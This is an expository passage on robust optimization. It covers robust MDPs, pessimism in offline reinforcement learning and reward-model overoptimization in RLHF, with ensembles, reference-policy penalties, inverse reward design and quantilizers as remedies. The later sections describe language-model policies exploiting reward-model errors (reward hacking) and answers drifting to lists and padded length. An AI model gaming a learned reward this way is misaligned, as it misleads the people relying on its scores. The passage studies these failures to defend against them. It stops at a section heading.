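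Total variation reduces the data needed because nature can move a probability of σ to the worst state from any state, at every step. This brings the values of different states closer together, so estimation errors do less damage. But the saving comes from extreme pessimism, which leaves little long-run value to estimate. With σ = 0.1, the breakdown probability of the machine at full speed could be 11% instead of 1%, and its guaranteed value falls from 5,025 dollars to 841.

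The machine example also shows why chi-squared sets can need more data. If the estimated breakdown probability is p, the worst case in a chi-squared set is p + √(σp(1 − p)). For σ = 1, an estimate of 1% gives a worst case of about 11%, while an estimate of 0.25% gives about 5%. An estimation error of 0.75 percentage points therefore changes the worst case by almost six points. With total variation, the worst case is σ above either estimate, so the same error changes it by only 0.75 points.

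### From simulation to reality

Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator, and the policy then performs worse on the real machine because friction, weights or delays differ. This sim-to-real gap is a main motivation for robust MDPs. Even when the planner knows the simulator's probabilities exactly, the uncertainty set has to cover the difference between the simulator and the real world. More simulated data do not reduce that difference.

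Learning a robust policy is harder if the algorithm can only act in one training environment and cannot choose which states to sample. If a machine never breaks down in training, the algorithm never learns what happens after a breakdown. For cases where real conditions can lead to states that training never reaches, *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on the error that does not go to zero however long the training lasts, so no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal robust policy in general. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, study learning from a single unknown training environment and show that their method's regret is close to the lowest possible.

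Real robots also have too many states to estimate each one separately. Linear function approximation instead represents values as weighted sums of a limited number of features that describe states and actions. Robust versions often assume that transitions are mixtures of a few uncertain factors, much like the r-rectangular sets. The first methods with proven efficiency estimate the robust values optimistically and always take the action with the highest estimated value. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) examines whether methods that adjust a random policy directly can also be provably efficient.

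Practical methods usually follow the theory only loosely. Some train the policy under randomly varied physical conditions, and others train it against a second network that learns to disturb it. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 17 robust methods and tested them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including changes in the dynamics, noisy observations and delays. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Methods that keep interacting with an environment during training gained more from robustness than methods that learn from fixed data. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would help.

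## Pessimism when learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward using only a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but cannot freely experiment on patients.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) among the available actions.

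If an action is rare in the record, its estimated Q has a large error, and taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the overestimate also raises the estimated values of all earlier states that lead to the one where the action is taken. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner who can act corrects such errors by trying the action and seeing what it earns, which is impossible with a fixed record.

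### A record of 1,000 deliveries

Suppose the workshop must choose one of 12 couriers for all its future deliveries. The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one.

| Courier | Deliveries on record | On time in the record | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100 | 83% | 78% |
| Ten others | 1 each | 0% or 100% | 50% each |

The chance that all ten others were late is 0.1%, so at least one of them almost always has a perfect record. A workshop that chooses the courier with the highest average therefore almost always hires one who is late half the time. Its on-time rate is 30 percentage points lower than it would be with the best courier, even though 89% of its data is about that courier.

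More data does not necessarily help. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 observations, there are problems where this rule loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though about 91% of the data comes from the best action.

### The lower-confidence-limit rule

Pessimism means valuing each action at a lower confidence limit instead of its average. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze, the planner picks the action with the highest

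r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n(a) )

Here r̂(a) is the average reward of action a, n(a) is the number of times it was tried, and k is the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k averages are within b(a) of their true values. For 12 couriers and δ = 5%, the penalty b(a) is 1.757/√n(a).

| Courier | Average | Penalty (points) | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5.9 | 74.1% |
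| B | 83% | 17.6 | 65.4% |
| One delivery, on time | 100% | 175.7 | below zero |

The workshop now picks courier A. The general guarantee has a one-line proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as folklore. If a is the chosen action, a* is the best one and all the confidence intervals are correct, then

r(a*) − r(a) ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(a) − b(a)] ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] ≤ 2b(a*)

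The first step holds because a is at least as good as its lower limit, and the second holds because no action has a higher lower limit than a. The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best action, here 11.8 points. The bound does not depend on the penalties of the other couriers.

### Why only the best policy needs good data

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends this result to decisions over H steps. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it estimates Q from the record, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) and takes the maximum over actions. With finitely many states and actions, the penalty can be proportional to H/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, as in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021). Here n is the number of times the record contains action a in state s at step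 h.

The proof starts from the error at a single step. Let ιₕ(s, a) be the value an action would have under the true rewards and transitions, using the planner's estimates for the next step, minus the planner's estimate for the action. A negative ι means that the planner overestimates the action. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the learned one, the regret is at most

Σ E_π* ιₕ − Σ E_π̂ ιₕ

where each average is over the states and actions that the policy visits. The second sum causes the trouble. The same data determine both the errors and the learned policy, so that policy tends to visit overestimated actions, where ι is negative. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, ι is never negative and the second sum cannot add to the regret. Since ι is also at most 2Γ,

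regret ≤ 2 Σ E_π* Γₕ(s, a)

This average covers only the best policy's path. Quadrupling the records of every step on that path cuts the bound by about half, while extra records of other actions leave it almost unchanged. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of steps and the number of features that describe the problem.

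Coverage is how well the record represents the states and actions that a policy visits. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the record. For the couriers, C* is 1/0.89, or 1.12. With one state and N observations, the regret of the pessimistic rule is of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier theory usually required good coverage of every policy. Even if the record covers the best policy poorly, the rule does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers well.

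In large problems, the data need not contain every state the policy visits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that when values are linear in a set of features, it is enough for the data to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses.

Xiao and colleagues question whether these results show that pessimism is the best choice. They prove that, when the number of records per action is fixed, adding the penalty, subtracting it or ignoring it all give the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. The worst case includes problems in which the best action has the fewest records, and pessimism does badly on those. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude such problems by assuming that the best action makes up at least a share 1/C* of the data. The case for pessimism therefore depends on whether the people who produced the data often chose well.

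Some results support pessimism without that assumption. If the actions with many records are picked at random from k actions, pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism in at least a fraction 1 − 1/k of cases. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, pessimism did better than optimism in half of the problems with two actions and in nearly all problems with many actions.

### Conservative Q-learning and learned models

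A robot rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so practical methods cannot rely on counts. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to estimate Q. To the usual squared error in the Bellman equation it adds

α × { average of log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q over the recorded actions }

The first average is close to the highest Q in each state, so training lowers unusually high values. The second average raises the values of actions in the data, which offsets the reduction for common actions.

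Kumar and colleagues also analyze a simpler variant, which reduces the value of always choosing courier a by α(1/p − 1), where p is that courier's share of the record. The reduction is 0.12α for A, 9α for B and 999α for each of the others. With α = 0.01, A is worth 79.9% and B 74%, and the others fall below zero, so the workshop again chooses A. The reductions depend on shares, not counts, so α should shrink as the record grows.

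Conservative Q-learning did much better than other methods in some early tests on D4RL, a collection of offline test problems in which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On data that mixed random and expert walking, it scored 91.1, while the best of the five other methods scored 2.7. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 61.2 and all the others scored zero. But on some data with many expert examples, copying the recorded actions worked just as well.

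Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, u is often the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. If u bounds the model's error, the resulting policy is provably almost as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method, MOReL, which discourages the policy from leaving known regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty like MOPO's to real robots.

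Disagreement among models is an imperfect measure, because models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the training data contain examples of it.

Pessimism also does not address every cause of bad estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* cites a 1996 result that a standard way of fitting Q can diverge even with infinite data and a linear model that can represent the correct Q.

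### Newer methods and benchmarks

By 2024, researchers had largely exhausted D4RL as a test, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026). *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) makes D4RL harder by using only 10,000 recorded steps per task. Most recent papers use OGBench, which has longer and more varied robot tasks. OGBench originally tested reaching arbitrary goals, but researchers now often fix one of five goals in each environment and reward progress towards it, as *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

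Many newer methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions instead of subtracting an explicit penalty from Q. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates actions outside the record. ReBRAC penalizes the distance from recorded actions, and flow Q-learning (FQL) uses a more flexible model of those actions. Value Flows estimates the whole distribution of the total reward. The table compares these methods with ALBUM (*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), ReBF (*Retimed Bellman Flows*, 2026), and PA-BFM (*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, 2026). The figures are average success rates in percent, calculated from the results for individual tasks.

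| Environment | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | Value Flows | Method from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, five tasks | 53 | 81 | 79 | – | 90 (ALBUM) |
| Giant maze, five tasks | 4 | 26 | 9 | – | 28 (ALBUM) |
| Moving two cubes, four tasks | 7 | – | 31 | 69 | 74 (ReBF) |
| Medium maze from images, four tasks | 84 | 85 | 41 | 76 | 91 (PA-BFM) |

Progress has been uneven. In the giant maze, ALBUM succeeds 76% of the time on one task but never on another. In the image-based maze, IQL beats two newer methods.

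The ReBF figures are probably too high, because they use the best-scoring version of the policy from each training run. This selection favours versions that were lucky in testing. It also requires trying out the policies, which a planner with only a fixed record cannot do.

### What pessimism gives up

Suppose one of the ten little-used couriers has a true on-time rate of 95%. If its recorded rate were also 95%, it would need 71 recorded deliveries for its lower limit to exceed A's 74.1%. But a workshop that always hires A collects data only on A, so A's lower limit rises towards 80% and the better courier never gets another delivery. A stronger penalty makes this worse, and in the extreme the rule picks the most common action in the record regardless of reward.

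Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, study this drawback of pessimism using an example with two actions. In the recorded data, one action succeeds half the time and the other was never tried. The planner then has 100 rounds in which to choose between them and can learn from the results. A sufficiently pessimistic planner always takes the known action and expects 50 successes.

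A planner could instead try the unknown action ten times and keep it only if it succeeds at least six times. If the action's true success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, the planner gets about 60 successes on average. If the action never works, the planner gives up five successes by trying it.

Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY on this idea. It trains a policy to do well on average across several plausible models of the environment and to adapt as it observes more. On 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. On realistic tasks it did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or when the behaviour was mediocre and the data's coverage was moderate.

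NEUBAY has no penalty, so it limits overestimation by simulating 64 to 512 steps ahead instead of a few. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value at the end of a simulation keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256. Errors in that estimate matter much less in a long simulation, but errors in the model accumulate over more steps, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ too much.

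### Why online learning uses optimism

When a planner can keep collecting data, a standard rule is to pick the action with the highest upper confidence limit, r̂(a) + b(a). Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped. The same kind of proof as before gives

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) ≤ r(a) + 2b(a)

Regret is now at most twice the uncertainty of the chosen action rather than of the best one. With a fixed record, the workshop would choose a courier with one punctual delivery, and the bound would be a useless 351 points. If the workshop can switch couriers after each delivery, every choice adds an observation and shrinks b(a). The upper limit of a courier who is punctual half the time falls below A's after about 24 deliveries.

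Testing all ten little-used couriers this way causes about 70 extra late deliveries. If one of them was on time 95% of the time, switching to it would make up for those within about 500 deliveries. Optimism makes sense here because trying an overrated courier soon corrects the estimate, while an underrated courier may never be tried again. If the workshop must commit to one courier permanently, it cannot use what it learns, and pessimism is safer if the record includes enough deliveries by a good courier.

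### Pessimism and ambiguity sets

The pessimistic rule is also a robust rule. Suppose the workshop considers every combination of on-time rates in which each courier's rate is within b(a) of its average. The worst rate for each courier is then its lower limit, so the robust choice and the pessimistic choice are the same.

In problems with several steps, the robust Bellman equation for a rectangular set has a similar effect, because using the worst distribution in the set lowers the expected value of the next state. For a chi-squared set, this penalty is at most √σ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. If the radius σ is proportional to 1/n, the penalty shrinks like 1/√n, as b(a) does.

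*Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this connection to learn from fixed data. An uncertainty set large enough to contain the true transition probabilities makes the method too cautious. With a smaller set, the amount of data needed to reach a regret of ε with S states is proportional to SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) in large samples. This matches the best results for methods based on lower confidence bounds.

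When errors in different states are linked, a non-rectangular set can exclude worst cases that cannot occur together, but separate penalties cannot. Conservative Q-learning can bound a policy's average value without bounding the value of every action, so Kumar and colleagues expect it to be less cautious than robust MDPs.

They also differ when the environment changes. Suppose upcoming roadworks could lower courier A's on-time rate by up to 15 points but will not affect B. With unlimited past data, the confidence penalties vanish and the workshop chooses A, whose on-time rate is 80% against B's 78%. With an ambiguity set that allows for the roadworks, A's worst-case rate is 65%, so the workshop chooses B. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) combines the two protections, using a total-variation set to account for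 differences between training and deployment, and a penalty to account for limited data.

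## Protection against errors in a learned reward

The delivery record contained true rewards, because each delivery was either on time or late. Nobody can write down a similar rule for the quality of a chatbot's answers, so developers estimate a reward from people's judgements. The estimate contains errors, and an optimizer favors answers whose estimated reward is too high. The problems below maximize rewards and quality.

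To collect the data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer y a score r(y), to match these choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance of being preferred. Two methods are commonly used to optimize the score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model itself, the policy π, to raise its average score. RLHF often subtracts a penalty λD(π, π₀), where D is the relative entropy and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before this training.

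### How quality can fall while the score rises

Random noise in the scores causes the optimizer's curse, but it does not by itself make quality fall. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, answers with higher scores are still better on average. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated in the answers that optimization favours.

This example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The reference policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad answer 1.0. For a penalty weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

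| Penalty weight λ | Relative entropy | Share of bad answers | Average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2% | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.853 | 0.822 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 10% | 0.897 | 0.839 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 23% | 0.923 | 0.784 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.986 | 0.471 |

As optimization gets stronger, it shifts from mainly replacing mediocre answers with good ones to replacing good answers with the bad one, a pattern called overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, and that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

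### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and his co-authors used most of them to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the proxy score and tracked the gold score. With d = √D(π, π₀), the gain in gold score followed

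- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. The formula came from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

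Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies, and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If the qualities of the possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then with M comparisons and a relative entropy of at most K,

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

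The limit from K holds because a policy close to the reference cannot concentrate on very rare answers. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the others. The expected best of 2M answers is at most σ√(2 ln 2M) above average, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this bound by only 37%. In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

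Other recent experiments show the same divergence with different kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on rubrics, lists of criteria that a weaker language model checks. A stronger model graded the same answers. On medical questions, the stronger model's score for the largest trained model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker model's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

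The distance from the reference policy does not always show that a model is getting worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trains a model for legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged relative entropy stayed below 0.01.

### Several reward models as an uncertainty set

One protection is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and compared two cautious scores with the plain average:

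- worst case: the lowest of the five scores
- variance-penalized: the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores

The first treats the five models as a finite uncertainty set. It takes the lowest score for each answer separately, so the scores for different answers can come from different models, as in a rectangular set. The second lowers the scores of answers on which the models disagree, much like a confidence penalty in offline reinforcement learning.

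Coste and his co-authors judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some tests they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious score led to overoptimization. With mislabelled data, using a cautious score made the final gold score up to about 75% higher than using a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores prevented overoptimization when combined with a small relative-entropy penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

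Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human comparisons. They varied the seed either only in the final training on comparisons or from the start of pretraining, the much longer first phase in which a model learns from general text. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored best-of-n summaries above those of the unoptimized policy.

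| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five, different final training | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The lowest-score rule was generally worse than the alternatives. Ensembles also failed when all members shared an error. If five models all overrate lists by the same amount, their lowest score is as wrong as their average. In the human data for a chatbot, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After optimization against the ensemble, about half of the answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing an ensemble removes independent errors but leads to the policy that is best for the shared, biased average.

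### The reference-policy penalty as robustness

The relative-entropy penalty is equivalent to protection against a particular set of reward errors. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the score of answer y is too high, and let the uncertainty set contain all errors with

Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/λ) ≤ 1

Then, for every policy π,

E_π r − λD(π, π₀) = min over Δ in the set of E_π(r − Δ)

To prove this, let M be the sum on the left of the constraint. The inequality behind the relative-entropy dual for ambiguity sets then gives E_πΔ ≤ λD(π, π₀) + λ ln M. For errors in the set, ln M is at most zero, so E_πΔ ≤ λD(π, π₀). The two sides are equal when Δ(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is in the set because it makes M equal to 1. Maximizing the penalized score is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case score over the set.

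*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves a general version of this duality, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the set and its worst case. A larger λ gives a larger set. The constraint requires that if some scores are too high, others are too low, and it allows larger errors on rare answers because π₀(y) gives them little weight.

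In the three-answer example with λ = 0.1, the penalized score is 0.844. The worst case lowers the bad answer's score by 0.156 and the good answer's by 0.056, and raises the mediocre answer's by 0.244. All three then score 0.844, so changing the policy would not help. But the actual error is outside the set, because the bad answer's score is 0.6 too high and no other score is too low. The policy's true quality is therefore 0.839, slightly below the guaranteed 0.844. With λ = 0.02, the set is much smaller, and the true quality is 0.471 instead of the guaranteed 0.925.

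The duality therefore shows which errors the penalty covers, but not that reward models make such errors. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Robust preference learning

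Distributionally robust methods instead allow for errors in the preference data. The simplest version, group DRO, divides the data into groups, such as different kinds of users, and maximizes the result for the worst-off group. Suppose one policy satisfies 90% of a large group and 40% of a small one, while another satisfies 70% of each. Group DRO would choose the second, which lowers average satisfaction from 80% to 70% if the large group makes up 80% of users. The second policy has the higher average only if the small group makes up more than 40% of users.

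*TPO* (2026) adds uncertainty within each group, about the mix of prompts and the preferences for each pair of answers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the uncertainty set smaller by treating only the preferences as uncertain. It argues that more data will reduce errors in the mix of prompts and answers but will not remove human disagreement. The size of the set matters because earlier robust methods may struggle to improve results on unfamiliar data without losing performance on familiar data, according to *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026).

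Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured such a loss. Their set contains all scores that differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total for each prompt. The worst case takes δ from the policy's most likely answer, so standard DRO maximizes

average score − δ × (highest probability of any answer)

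If two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and δ is 0.5, DRO chooses each half the time. It would do the same if the scores were swapped, so it ignores the ranking. Wang and his co-authors propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead, which chooses the higher-scored answer 60% of the time. They prove that the regret version achieves at least as much true quality as DRO if the reward model ranks all answers correctly. If the ranking is wrong, as it was for the bad answer in the earlier example, DRO can be better.

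They trained a policy with 500 million parameters and recorded each method's largest improvement in gold score over the initial policy. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms without special protection against reward errors.

| Method | Highest gold score |
|---|---|
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
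| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Regret version of DRO | 1.43 |

Standard DRO reached a peak about a third lower than PPO's, and both ensembles also did worse than PPO. This seems to contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, but they used different models and data, and they compared scores after a fixed amount of training rather than at their peak. Comparing peaks assumes that the developer knows when to stop training, which removes much of the benefit of protection.

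Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on any single one. Its benefit depends heavily on when it is measured. For the largest model on science questions, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the peak gold score from 67.5% to 69.8%, but it raised the average over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. Across all models and both subjects, the score on the full training rubric fell by at most 0.6 points. The method slowed overoptimization but did not stop it, since the gold score still fell 16 points from its peak.

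### Inferring what the designer meant

Rewards that people write by hand can also be wrong, especially in situations that the designer did not consider. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

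P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

The constant β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards. The planner samples possible rewards from this distribution and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value over the sample, which serves as an uncertainty set.

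Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in summer and gives it a penalty of 1 per metre on any surface. In winter, the robot can cross 5 metres of ice or take an 8-metre detour. There was no ice in training, so the designer would have chosen the same reward whatever the true penalty for ice. If the sampled penalties for ice are 1, 2 and 4 per metre, crossing could incur a penalty of 20, so the robot takes the detour. If ice is in fact no worse than other surfaces, the robot incurs a penalty of 8 instead of 5. The protection works only if the robot represents ice as a separate feature and the prior allows ice to have a high penalty.

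*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces uncertainty about the true reward by asking the designer to choose between reward functions, selecting the questions that reveal the most. This method did substantially better in new environments than the original inverse reward design.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the harm from a wrong objective without modelling the errors. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, P₀, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by score and samples one from the top fraction q of P₀.

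Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a, which nobody needs to know. The quantilizer's distribution Q either excludes an action or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P₀(a)c(a)

With q = 10%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, however wrong the scores are. No other rule with this guarantee for every possible harm has a higher average score. The guarantee must hold even when only one action is harmful, so a rule must keep each action's probability at or below P₀(a)/q. The quantilizer achieves the highest average score within these limits by starting with the highest-scoring action and giving each action in turn as much probability as its limit allows, until the total reaches 1.

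In the three-answer example, the top half of the reference distribution (q = 50%) consists of the bad answer and most of the good ones. Sampling from it returns the bad answer 4% of the time and has an average true quality of 0.88, higher than that of any policy in the earlier table. At q = 10% the quality is 0.80, and at q = 2% only the bad answer is left.

The same limit applies to excellent actions. If P₀ includes an excellent action 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 10% takes it at most 1% of the time. The bound is also weak if P₀ itself is dangerous, or if the system quantilizes many steps separately. Over five steps with q = 10%, a sequence of actions can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as under P₀.

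### Heavy-tailed errors

A relative-entropy penalty gives no such bound on harm, because it limits only the average logarithm of the probability ratio. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 10/t to answers with scores above t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises its average score by about 10 or more. The table shows the relative entropy for two distributions of the score under the reference policy. Scores exceed x with probability 1/x² in the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed one.

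| Threshold t | Probability of such answers | Relative entropy, heavy tail | Relative entropy, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the learned reward has a heavy tail, the policy can raise its average score by a given amount for almost no penalty by choosing ever rarer answers with ever higher scores. The average score can even grow without limit while the relative entropy between the policy and the reference policy goes to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, its average then stays close to that of the reference policy, so the increase in score comes from errors.

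The duality also shows this. For heavy-tailed errors, the sum Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/λ) is infinite for every λ, so no penalty weight gives a set that contains them.

The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as is usual in RLHF, but does not require errors to be independent of quality. It proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. If errors and quality are instead independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero. Kwa and his co-authors note that errors and quality do not seem to be independent in practice.

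A quantilizer can still select for errors in the learned reward. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average of the reference distribution as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q therefore improves average quality very little, although its bound on harm still holds.

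Kwa and his co-authors also tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one model's scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They searched for texts with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a relative entropy of 13. This model's results on random strings of words were less clear. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the scores, but a cap does not prevent overoptimization. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 1, yet strong optimization still makes the policy worse than the reference.

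## Whether the trade carries over to AI objectives

The robust plan for the drug maker lowered the computed profit by 6% but made it reliable. Reward-model ensembles, reference-policy penalties and quantilizers aim for a similar trade: an AI system gives up a modest, known amount of value and in return avoids results that people would strongly reject. The argument that this works for AI objectives as it does in operations research has six premises:

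1. The true objective is in the set of objectives that the system guards against.
2. Developers can choose the size of the set from data.
3. The errors in the objective do not respond to the optimization.
4. The system can compute the worst case or approximate it well.
5. The system has an acceptable action to fall back on.
6. Developers can compare the protection and its cost in the same units.

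Rewards and values are maximized below.

### Wrong weights and missing considerations

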